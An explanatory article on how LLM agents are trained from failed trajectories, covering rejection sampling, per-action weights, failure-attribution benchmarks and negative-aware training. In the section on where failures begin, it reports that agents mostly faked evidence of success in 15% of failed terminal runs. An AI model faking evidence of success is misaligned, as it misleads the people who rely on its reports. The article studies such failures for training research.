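# Learning from failed trajectories in LLM agent training: blaming every action or crediting the helpful ones

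## How agents are trained on trajectories, and what can be done with a failed one

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by acting in software, such as a web shop, a text game or a code repository. It reads an instruction, writes a command, reads the software's reply and writes the next command, until it finishes or runs out of steps. Developers improve these agents largely by training them on records of earlier attempts, called trajectories, and on hard tasks more than half of these can end in failure. Methods for learning from failed trajectories differ mostly in how they assign blame. Some treat every action in a failed attempt as bad, while others look for the actions that were right and keep them.

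The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write it as

$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1}, a_n)$$

where $u$ is the instruction, each $a_j$ is an action and each $o_j$ is the environment's reply. An action here means a whole turn of the agent: the command plus any reasoning the model writes before it. The model under training is the policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over the next action given the history so far. With $h_j$ for the history before action $j$, the probability the policy gives to a trajectory is a product over its actions:

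$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)$$

When the attempt ends, a program checks the result and returns an outcome reward between 0 and 1, with 1 for success. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025), every intermediate step earns zero. A failed trajectory is therefore one whose final result fell short of success, however good its individual actions were. Learning from it is difficult because a single reward at the end doesn't distinguish the good actions from the bad ones.

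### The test environments

Four environments recur in the experiments. For WebShop, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) filled a simulated online store with 1.18 million real Amazon products and collected 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent searches, clicks through result and product pages, and ends the attempt by buying something. Only the purchase earns a reward:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matched attributes} + \text{matched options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}$$

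The term $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score for products of the wrong kind, and the price term is either 1 or 0. Success requires $r = 1$, so an agent can score 0.75 and still fail.

ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), is a text simulator with ten connected locations and 30 tasks from the elementary-school science curriculum, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. An agent earns points for completing subgoals, which add up to a score between 0 and 1. The expert trajectories that Song and colleagues used average 14.4 turns in ScienceWorld, compared with 4.9 in WebShop.

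In ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), the agent does household chores through text commands, such as heating a potato and putting it on the countertop. There are six types of chore and 3,553 training tasks, with one test set in familiar rooms and another in rooms the agent has never seen. The agent gets the full reward if it completes the task and none otherwise.

SWE-bench is the closest of the four to paid work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took 2,294 real issues from 12 Python repositories on GitHub. The agent has to edit the code, and it succeeds if its patch applies and all the associated tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers reviewed. It is no longer a good measure of the strongest models, and in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting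 scores on it. One reason was that the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Another was that many problems were flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had material flaws in the tests or the description. Many of those tests reject working fixes, for example because they import a function whose name the issue never mentions. Similar test suites are used to label training trajectories as successes or failures, so some "failed" trajectories presumably contain a correct solution.

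### Imitation, and throwing the failures away

The basic training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the actions in a chosen set of trajectories. The trainer joins the instruction, the actions and the replies into one long text, splits it into tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log \pi_\theta(t_l \mid t_{<l})$$

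The factor $m_l$ is the loss mask, which is 1 if the token belongs to one of the agent's actions and 0 otherwise. Without it, training would also teach the model to predict the shop's web pages. Masked tokens add nothing to the loss, but they stay in the context, so the model still uses them to predict its next action.

SFT teaches a model to copy every example it is trained on, so the obvious precaution is to train only on successes. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called this rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from a fine-tuned model. They then removed solutions with wrong answers or wrong calculations, along with near-duplicates, and trained on the rest together with the original data. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K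 rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on its own samples, which were nearly all correct but too similar.

For agents, the procedure usually starts with trajectories from an expert, which can be a stronger model, a person or a program. The smaller model imitates the expert's successes, then attempts the training tasks itself, adds its own successes to the training data and trains again, for several rounds. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes RFT as a standard method for LLM agents. For *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The filter kept 40,820 successful trajectories, about one for every four pairings of task and harness.

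Under RFT, a task that is never solved adds nothing to the training set. Suppose the model gets ten tries at each task. A task it solves 90% of the time yields nine training trajectories on average, and a task it solves 2% of the time yields 0.2, with an 82% chance of yielding none. The training set therefore over-represents tasks the model can already solve. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a popular synthetic maths dataset contained no new correct solution for 51.1% of the hardest training problems. In WebShop, Lan and colleagues started with GPT-4 as the expert, which solved only about 35% of the training tasks. Later rounds of RFT solved roughly half of the remaining tasks, but the agent learned nothing from the expert's attempts at the tasks that stayed unsolved.

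One remedy is to make more attempts at the hard tasks. Tong and colleagues kept sampling until hard problems were adequately represented among the correct solutions, and found that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve over 90% of a set of competition problems at least once in a hundred or so attempts. *EvoCUA* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer, giving more compute to tasks with mixed results. A hundred attempts take little compute for a maths problem but much more for long agent tasks, such as the software trajectories in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which average 116 tool calls each. Extra attempts also helped little in WebShop, where making six attempts per task in each round instead of one raised RFT's result from 52.0% to 53.6%.

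The idea that a failed attempt holds usable information is older than language models. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, taught a robot tasks such as tipping a foam block onto its end, using only failed human attempts. The robot tried movements similar to the failed ones without copying them exactly, staying close to the human attempts where they agreed and moving further away where they varied. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, inferred a reward function from both successful and failed demonstrations, using the failed ones as examples of behaviour the learned policy should not resemble. Their method learned faster and generalised better than one that used only successes, especially when successes were few.

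### A signed weight for each action

The logarithm turns the product of action probabilities into a sum, so each action adds its own term to the training objective. One can then put a separate weight on each term:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)$$

Training pushes $J$ up. A positive $w_j$ makes action $a_j$ more likely after history $h_j$, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it out of the loss. Slinko and colleagues write their loss this way with weights of 0 and 1. Allowing negative weights brings most other methods into the same notation, including reinforcement learning, where the weight goes by the name of advantage. For an action in a failed trajectory the options are:

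- Imitate it, $w_j = +1$, as if the attempt had succeeded.
- Ignore it, $w_j = 0$. RFT does this to every action of a failed trajectory, and a loss mask can do it to selected ones.
- Lower its probability, $w_j < 0$. Exploration-based trajectory optimization, the method of Song and colleagues, does so by ranking the failed trajectory below a successful one.
- Imitate it under a label or a changed goal. The weight is $+1$, but the term becomes $\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid c, h_j)$, where $c$ is a note that the attempt failed, or a new instruction (in place of the old one) that fits what the agent actually achieved.
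- Replace it. The old action gets zero or a negative weight, and a better action $a'_j$ at the same point gets $+1$. *WEFT* (2026) does this in larger pieces: when one part of a long job fails, the system restores the state from before that part and has the teacher model retry only that.

### Five actions in a shop

An invented example shows why the choice matters. The agent's instruction is to buy a blue ceramic teapot in the one-litre size for under 40 dollars. It shops in a simplified version of WebShop, where it can buy directly from the list of results and reopen that list by going back to the search.

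The agent searches for "blue ceramic teapot one litre", which is a good query. Every teapot on the first page costs too much, so it moves to the next page. That page lists the right teapot at 32 dollars, but the agent clicks on a cheaper one whose title gives its size as 0.6 litres. On the product page it notices the size and goes back to the search. Then it buys a blue one-litre ceramic teapot for 55 dollars. The purchase matches one attribute and two options but misses the price, so WebShop's formula gives a reward of 3/4 and the trajectory counts as failed.

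| Action | Imitate all | Ignore all | Penalise all | Judged singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good search | +1 | 0 | −1 | + |
| 2. Next page | +1 | 0 | −1 | + |
| 3. Click on the small teapot | +1 | 0 | −1 | − |
| 4. Back to the search | +1 | 0 | −1 | + |
| 5. Purchase over the price limit | +1 | 0 | −1 | − |

Imitating every action gives actions 3 and 5 the wrong sign, while penalising every action gives 1, 2 and 4 the wrong sign. Ignoring the whole trajectory avoids both errors but discards the three useful actions. Action 4 may be the most valuable of these, because it shows how to recover from a misclick, which a trajectory without misclicks can't show. Its weight applies to $\log \pi_\theta(a_4 \mid h_4)$, where $h_4$ contains the mistake. A trainer can therefore teach the recovery without teaching the error by masking action 3 in the loss but keeping it in $h_4$.

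Lan and colleagues found that their RFT-trained agent often failed to make these moves on the tasks it could not solve. Instead of going to the next page or going back, it chose a poor product from the list in front of it.

The damage from imitating everything shows up in experiments. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all 11,338 expert trajectories for WebShop and got a success rate of 37.2%; the 4,106 successful ones alone gave 46.4%. (On a quarter of the data the two came out level, at 39.6%.)

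Slinko and colleagues found a much smaller drop from adding failed trajectories. Their student model resolved 30.9% of issues on SWE-bench Verified after training on 5,000 successful trajectories, and 28.5% when they added 5,000 failed ones. Imitating only the failed trajectories raised the model's score from 7.0% before training to about 28%. Part of that gain probably came from the student learning how to use the tools at all. Still, the gain would be hard to explain if most actions in those trajectories were bad, and penalizing every action equally would discourage the ones that produced it.

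The uniform penalty may still work. A good search query also appears in successful attempts, where it gets a positive weight, so over thousands of attempts the updates with the wrong sign may largely cancel out. The last column of the table was easy to fill in only because the example is invented. WebShop would have returned a single score of 0.75 for the whole attempt, without scoring individual clicks.

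## What failed trajectories contain, and how well the faulty step can be found

Several research groups have marked the mistakes in failed runs. In the studies that labelled every step, roughly 80 to 90% of the steps were sound. Finding the bad steps automatically is much harder. On long runs, strong language models identify the decisive mistake at most about a third of the time.

### Where failures begin

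*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as setting up a shared folder with the right permissions. It covers runs by seven models, each in three harnesses, on 89 tasks. Of the 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people read each failed run and settled the labels, with high agreement.

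The annotators marked three points in every failed run: the decisive error, which determined the failure; the point of no return, after which the agent never recovered; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no return by about step 12 and the first visible sign by about step 16. The point of no return only describes what the agent did, so a fresh attempt from the same state might still succeed.

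In a typical failed run, about a quarter of the actions come before the decisive error. The rest are a mix of good and bad. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository silently failed at step 2, and it didn't check. It spent steps 7 to 22 writing pages in the wrong directory, until an error message at step 23 exposed the problem. The task required those pages, so penalising the steps discourages the model from writing web pages it should write, but rewarding them encourages it to carry on without checking where it is.

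Other failed runs contained less usable work. In 24% of failed runs, agents spent most of their steps after the point of no return repairing the wrong problem. In another 15%, they mostly repeated an approach that wasn't working, and in a further 15% they mostly faked evidence of success.

Successful runs also contained errors. In 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one, so an agent trained only on successes still learns to imitate some mistakes. Successful and failed runs differed more in how the agent responded to errors. Before the point of no return, the agent reacted to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones.

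### How many steps are wrong

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled labels for every step of 2,416 terminal and software runs to train Scout, a small model for finding mistakes. In the terminal data, 829 runs contained at least one wrong step, and these runs had 6,257 wrong steps in total, or about 7.5 each. In the software data, 259 runs contained 737 wrong steps, or about 2.8 each. Failed runs in the benchmark they built from the same corpus average 35 steps in the terminal and 28 in software, so very roughly a fifth of the steps were wrong in the terminal runs with mistakes and a tenth in the software ones.

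These runs all contain a mistake, but agents still solved the task in about 19% of the terminal runs and 72% of the software runs, where failing tests often exposed the error.

Wrong steps came in clusters. In the terminal runs, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. The last step is a poor place to look for the fault, because it was correct in about 84% of failed runs.

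Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, ran Kimi K2.7 Code on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents add new features to existing repositories, and 83 runs failed. In 84% of those failures, the agent broke no test that had passed before. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 59% of failed runs passed at least 80%.

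In one near-miss, one of the task's 20 requirements was to write two functions as methods of a particular object. The agent wrote both functions but put them outside the object. Its code passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the 16 that called the methods.

A test score measures the final code, not the actions that produced it, so a near-miss suggests but doesn't prove that most of the agent's work was good. An agent can waste half its steps and still pass 86% of the tests, or fail every test because of one bad edit.

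### What counts as a bad step

The studies define errors differently. Rahman and colleagues call a step wrong if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong on the evidence available at the time and leads the task away from any path to a solution. Zhao and colleagues identify the decisive error in hindsight, and when they study recovery, they count smaller errors that the agent later fixes.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a third definition. A step is faulty if it contains an error, such as an invented fact or a wrong tool argument, that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected. They labelled 88 failed runs of a tool-using agent. The runs averaged 7.3 steps, of which 1.56 were faulty.

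| Study | Runs examined | What the study counts | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed terminal runs | The error that determined the failure | Median at step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | 829 terminal and 259 software runs with a mistake | Decisions that were wrong at the time and led away from a solution | 7.5 and 2.8 per run |
| Yeh and colleagues | 88 failed tool-use runs | Uncorrected errors that contributed to the failure | 1.56 per run |
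| Mehta and colleagues | 83 failed software runs | Failed tests, with no labels on steps | Median run passed 86% of target tests |

The choice of definition changes the results a great deal. Zhao and colleagues found an error in 71% of successful terminal runs, and Rahman and colleagues in only 23%, even though both drew on the same public collection. Both also found a median first mistake at step 7 in terminal runs, but because of the shared source, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent samples.

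The agent in the invented teapot example makes two mistakes, a misclick that it undoes and the purchase. For Zhao and colleagues, the purchase is the decisive error. Yeh and colleagues would also count only the purchase, since the agent corrected the click. Rahman and colleagues probably would too, because opening a product page doesn't remove any of the agent's options. But a trainer who wants fewer misclicks also needs to label the click.

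### Naming the decisive step

Failure attribution is the task of reading a failed trajectory and naming the step that caused the failure. The usual definition is counterfactual. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

$$t^\star = \min\{\, t : \text{correcting } a_t \text{ alone turns the failure into a success} \,\}$$

Read literally, this definition points to the misclick in the teapot example, because an agent that had clicked on the right teapot would have bought it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the faulty step as the earliest one that introduced the error responsible for the failure. That wording points to the purchase.

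Who&When, the commonly used benchmark, contains 184 failed trajectories from systems in which several LLM agents work together on research and web tasks. Each trajectory has one step annotated as decisive. An automatically generated part has 126 runs of at most ten turns. The other 58 runs average 52 turns, and the longest has 130.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared many methods on it, without giving any of them the correct answer to the task. The scores below are the percentage of runs in which a method identified the exact annotated step. The last three methods all use the same 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read the runs.

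| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Longest step | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole run | 14.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5, reading the whole run | 18.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5, binary search | 41.8 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5 in ErrorProbe, a pipeline of several prompts | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| StepFinder, trained on labelled faults | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Flow-of-success method | 16.7 | 10.1 |
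| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 |

Asking a strong model to read the whole run and name the faulty step works badly. On the long runs, GPT-5 prompted this way did no better than chance and much worse than always guessing the longest step. More elaborate prompting helps a lot on the short runs and less on the long ones.

The flow-of-success method, by Yeh and colleagues, needs no labelled failures. It represents each step as a vector taken from a language model's internal activations, and trains a small network on about 100 successful runs to model how those vectors normally change over a run. In a failed run, it flags the steps furthest from the network's prediction as possibly faulty. However, it can flag unusual steps that are harmless and miss common mistakes that look normal.

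SOAP, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, starts from failed runs instead. It collects the vectors of all the steps in these runs and finds the main directions in which the vectors vary. Most steps are ordinary, so SOAP treats a step with little weight along a selected band of these directions as suspect and gives it a high score $S(s_t)$.

The most suspicious step is often a symptom. A wrong tool argument may look harmless, while the error messages and retries that follow stand out. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion backwards:

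$$\tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i$$

Here $B_i$ is an average of the later steps' scores, weighted toward the steps that draw most heavily on step $i$, as measured by the language model's attention. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much $B_i$ counts. The backward pass raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the long ones.

SOAP is only partly label-free, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings. The test sets are also small, with 63 short and 29 long runs per split, so each long run accounts for 3.4 percentage points of the long-run score. Still, SOAP's lead on the long runs is several times the variation between splits.

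Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get a score for each action from two versions of the same model, one before reinforcement learning and one after. Their progress advantage is

$$A(h_j, a_j) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The score is positive if reinforcement learning made the action more likely and negative if it made it less likely. Oh and colleagues prove that this equals the true advantage when the trained model is the exact optimum of a training objective that penalises drifting from the reference model. Real models only approximate that optimum. On Who&When, the score came close to the accuracy of a method trained for failure attribution. It also has the form a trainer needs, a signed number for every action.

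Rahman and colleagues tested how well models find the first mistake in longer tasks done by single agents. Of six strong models, GPT-5.5 did best on failed terminal runs, finding the mistake in 32.3% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on failed software runs, with 26.8%. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best scores to 54% and 49%. Newer models may do better, but model size alone didn't seem to help.

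Rahman and colleagues report that Scout, with only 4 billion parameters, locates mistakes better than these much larger judges. They first fine-tuned it on the step labels and then used reinforcement learning. Since most steps are correct, a model could get a decent reward by approving every step. To prevent this, they based the reward on Scout's accuracy on correct steps multiplied by its accuracy on wrong ones, which is zero if it approves or rejects every step.

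Scout also helped choose among several attempts at the same task, raising success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are good evidence that Scout can distinguish better runs from worse ones, but only indirect evidence that it correctly identifies the faulty step.

### Failures with no single faulty step

The faulty step is hard to find partly because some failed runs may not have a single decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues found none in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every one of their failed runs, but the two studies' terminal data overlap, so some of those errors are probably judgement calls.

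Omissions are one reason the faulty step is hard to locate. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement accounted for 14.9% of the decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues marked. In the near-miss with the two misplaced functions, an annotator can point to the edit that misplaced them. If the agent had never written them, every action might have been correct on its own, and the annotator could blame the plan that left them out, the last edit before the agent stopped, or the final check that missed the omission.

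A sensible search can also find nothing, because the information isn't there or the site words it differently. Yeh and colleagues treat the first failed search as reasonable exploration and count an error only if the agent repeats the query after seeing it fail. Under that rule, most of a run's steps can be unsuccessful searches without any of them counting as an error.

Sometimes the agent isn't at fault. Zhao and colleagues traced 8.8% of decisive errors to obstacles in the environment. Yeh and colleagues dropped 12 of their initial 100 failed runs because the agent hadn't caused the failure, for example when a search service kept timing out.

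The counterfactual definition also doesn't work when a run contains two independent mistakes that would each have caused it to fail. Correcting only one doesn't save the run, so no step qualifies as decisive. Yeh and colleagues point out that the test is hard to carry out even with one mistake, because annotators usually can't replay the run from the corrected step. They have to imagine what would have happened.

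### How often a method would credit the right action

Someone training an agent often knows the correct answer to the task, which makes the faulty step a little easier to find. With the answer supplied, the best method in the comparison by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reached 53.4% accuracy on the short runs of Who&When. The best score on the long runs stayed at 34.5%. A method that has to name the one decisive step is therefore likely to be right about half the time on runs of ten steps or fewer, and about a third of the time on longer ones.

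Crediting single actions is a different problem, because every action needs a weight. Yeh and colleagues tested their method on the 88 tool-use runs where they had labelled all the faulty steps. Of the steps it flagged, 44% were faulty, and it caught 48% of all the faulty steps. Only 22% of the steps GPT-5 flagged were faulty, compared with 28% for steps picked at random.

About 21 of every 100 actions in those runs were faulty. Treating the averages as if they applied to one large pool gives a rough count of what each training method would do with 100 actions:

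| Treatment | Sound actions penalised | Sound actions left out | Faulty actions imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise all | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore all | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| Imitate all | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Penalise flagged, imitate the rest | 13 | 0 | 11 |
| Mask flagged, imitate the rest | 0 | 13 | 11 |

Penalising the flagged actions gives 24 of the 100 actions the wrong sign, slightly more than the 21 from imitating everything. But it avoids imitating about half of the faulty actions, which may justify the extra errors if those actions are especially harmful. Masking the flagged actions looks safer at this level of accuracy, because it also avoids imitating about half of the faulty actions, and its 13 false alarms only remove some training data.

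Better detectors would change these numbers, but a detector can't be much more reliable than the labels used to train and test it. When two annotators independently marked the first mistake for Rahman and colleagues, their agreement on the step was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

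## Imitating failed trajectories under a label that says they failed

A trainer who can't find the faulty step can still keep the whole failed trajectory and label it a failure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) developed this method, negative-aware training, in *NAT* because successful trajectories were scarce. When GPT-3.5 generated training data for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, it solved 41% of the questions on the first try, another 8% on the second and 4% on the third. Wang and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited tries it would probably solve less than 60%.

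### How negative-aware training works

1. GPT-3.5 attempts each training question three times. It has a calculator for maths problems and a web search for the other questions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and sorts the trajectories into successes and failures.
3. The trainer adds a sentence to the task. Successes get "Please generate a solution that correctly answers the question", and failures get the same sentence with "incorrectly".
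4. A smaller model learns from all the trajectories by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the tools' replies masked in the loss.
5. At test time, every task carries the request for a correct solution.

With $c_+$ for the "correct" request and $c_-$ for the "incorrect" one, the objective is

$$J_{\text{NAT}}(\theta) = \sum_{e \in \text{successes}} \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid c_+, h_j) + \sum_{e \in \text{failures}} \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid c_-, h_j)$$

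NAT gives every action a weight of +1, including the faulty ones, so it doesn't penalise any action. An action loses probability only when training makes its alternatives more likely. NAT assigns blame only by labelling the whole attempt as failed. In the teapot example, the model would learn all five actions, from the good search to the overpriced purchase, as ways of answering a request for an incorrect solution.

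### How much the label adds

To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the extra data, Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the same successes and failures without labels, which they call negative-unaware training (NUT). They also compared NAT with two methods that can lower the probability of failed attempts: direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected text, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model was LLaMA-2-7B.

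| Training | Maths, average of four tests | HotpotQA, exact match | StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on successes | 50.98 | 27.8 | 55.4 |
| DPO | 49.64 | 26.4 | – |
| PPO | 51.11 | 28.2 | 60.0 |
| NUT | 54.85 | 28.8 | 62.4 |
| NAT | 55.87 | 29.6 | 65.8 |

About four-fifths of the maths gain came from adding failed trajectories without any label. This method, NUT, scored 3.87 points above SFT, and the label added another 1.02. On StrategyQA the label mattered more, accounting for 3.4 points of the 10.4-point gain. DPO and PPO had little room to explore in these experiments, so their low scores are weak evidence against them.

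The wording of the label made almost no difference. In a separate maths experiment, the model scored 63.55 with the normal labels and 63.33 when Wang and colleagues swapped them, using the "incorrect" request for successes and in the test. With two random strings as labels, it scored 64.04. Evidently the labels only need to distinguish the two groups. These scores vary by about as much as the label's gain in maths, so that gain could be partly noise. Still, NAT scored higher than NUT on all three kinds of task, and also when the model solved maths problems in plain text without a calculator (59.37 against 58.45).

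NAT beat SFT on four other models. Llama 3 8B gained 17 points on the maths tests, from an unusually low 42.6, while Qwen2.5-3B gained only 2 points from 77.9. On ToolBench, where agents call a wide range of software tools, the average rose from 34.1 to 37.3, but scores fell in two of the six categories.

### What a perfect label would teach

Asking for a correct solution amounts to asking for the actions that GPT-3.5 took when it succeeded. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what imitating those actions achieves. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the data, $Q(h,a)$ its chance of eventual success after taking action $a$, and $V(h)$ its average chance of success at that point. By Bayes' rule, the policy among successful attempts is

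$$\pi_+(a \mid h) = \pi_0(a \mid h)\,\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

Suppose a shopping agent goes to the next page half the time and clicks on a poor product the other half. Going to the next page leads to success 60% of the time and clicking on the poor product 20%, so the agent succeeds 40% of the time overall. In its successful trajectories, it went to the next page 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 75% of the time. An agent that copies this proportion succeeds 50% of the time. In the failed trajectories, the agent still went to the next page a third of the time, and NAT would train the model to make that good move in response to the "incorrect" request.

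Russo proved that exactly imitating successes never lowers the success rate but can barely raise it. The relative improvement at each decision equals the variance of $Q$ across the policy's actions, divided by the square of its mean. In the shopping example this is 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%, which matches the rise from 40% to 50%. If the two actions instead succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the overall rate rises from 50% to only 50.005%. Long tasks may contain many decisions where one action barely changes the odds.

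The formula for $\pi_+$ also has an awkward consequence for NAT. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the policy under the "correct" request would be exactly the one that comes from training on successes alone, and the failed trajectories would add nothing to it. NAT's gains must therefore come from working with limited data. The two requests share the same network, so what the model learns from failures spills over into its behaviour when someone asks for a correct solution. (*Learning from Failures* takes the successes-only policy as its baseline too: *Learning from Failures* (2026) is about when contrasting successes with failures improves on it.)

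### How many failures, and from which model

Failed trajectories help most when successes are few, as we would expect if the benefit comes from spillover. When Wang and colleagues held the number of failed maths trajectories at 10,000 and cut the successes from 5,000 to 500, NAT's advantage over SFT grew. With successes fixed at 2,000 or 5,000, accuracy rose as they added failures, up to around 11,000, where it levelled off.

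On HotpotQA, performance had leveled off by 2,000 successes, and adding failures to those made the model worse. Wang and colleagues therefore used only 500 successes for the HotpotQA results in the table. They had also removed failed attempts whose answers shared no words with the correct one.

The source of the failures mattered even more than their number. Wang and colleagues compared failed trajectories from GPT-3.5 with failed trajectories from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B:

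| Training data | With 2,000 successes | With 5,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 55.90 | 64.17 |
| Plus 10,000 GPT-3.5 failures | 64.64 | 67.42 |
| Plus 10,000 LLaMA-2-7B failures | 52.74 | 57.97 |

Training on the GPT-3.5 failures helped about as much as training on 3,000 extra successes. Training on the LLaMA failures hurt performance despite their labels, which shows that labeling failures doesn't stop a model from learning their bad behavior along with the good.

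This is probably because a stronger model gets further before it goes wrong. *ReflectRL* (2026) reports that failed reasoning from expert models stays valid for longer than that from other sources. But strength may not be the only factor. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that wrong-answer reasoning from more capable models could teach a model more than correct solutions written by people, and proposes that this is because the model-written text was closer to what the student would write itself. Near-misses also seem especially informative when training makes wrong answers less likely. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions had more influence than implausible ones.

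Wang and colleagues didn't find a measure that separates good failures from bad ones in advance.

### What the agent learns from failures

The failed trajectories improved the agent's reasoning and worsened its use of tools. Wang and colleagues counted how often each trained agent called a tool incorrectly on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Incorrect tool calls | Average turns |
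|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.6% | 3.6% | 3.1 |
| NUT | 44.4% | 10.5% | 3.9 |
| NAT | 46.9% | 7.9% | 3.7 |

Incorrect calls made up 4.0% of the calls in the successful training data and 15.3% after failed trajectories were added. An agent trained on this mix without labels copied many of the errors. Labeling the failures reduced the copying, but the agent made more than twice as many incorrect calls as one trained only on successes. Both agents trained on failures still solved more problems than the success-only agent, presumably because better planning outweighed the extra errors.

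Wang and colleagues also measured how well a model trained on 500 successes could predict the text of 100 successful trajectories it hadn't seen. Its predictions improved as the researchers added failures to its training data, so a model can learn some of what successful trajectories contain from failed ones. The improvement levelled off well short of the results from training on 2,500 successes.

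Finer labels helped in one test. HotpotQA gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, so Wang and colleagues split the failures at a score of 0.4 and gave each group its own request. At 1,000 failures, performance began to drop with a single label but was still rising with two. Each label still covers a whole trajectory, so it doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones within it.

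### Wrong answers as training data for reasoning

NUT's result raises the possibility that failures don't need a label. Several groups have tested this on written reasoning, where the model produces one long solution without acting in an environment.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large maths dataset. They then fine-tuned five models, some smaller than Qwen3-8B and some larger, on either the right solutions or the wrong ones. Both kinds of training led to about the same performance on maths. The models trained on wrong solutions scored 12 points higher on average on tests of general reasoning, and 4 points higher on tests of planning and medical knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.2 on general reasoning after training on wrong solutions, 51.4 after training on right ones and 65.6 after training on a mixture.

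Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in wrong solutions. Correct solutions resemble each other, while wrong ones contain 22 recurring kinds of error alongside steps that are often valid. In one example, the model reads each grid line on a graph as 40 miles instead of 20, then correctly computes the average speed from the wrong distance. The training loss also fell more slowly on wrong solutions, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign of less overfitting, and models trained on them considered more alternatives while reasoning. They therefore built a training method that gives more weight to examples on which the model has recently made little progress, which early in training are mostly wrong solutions.

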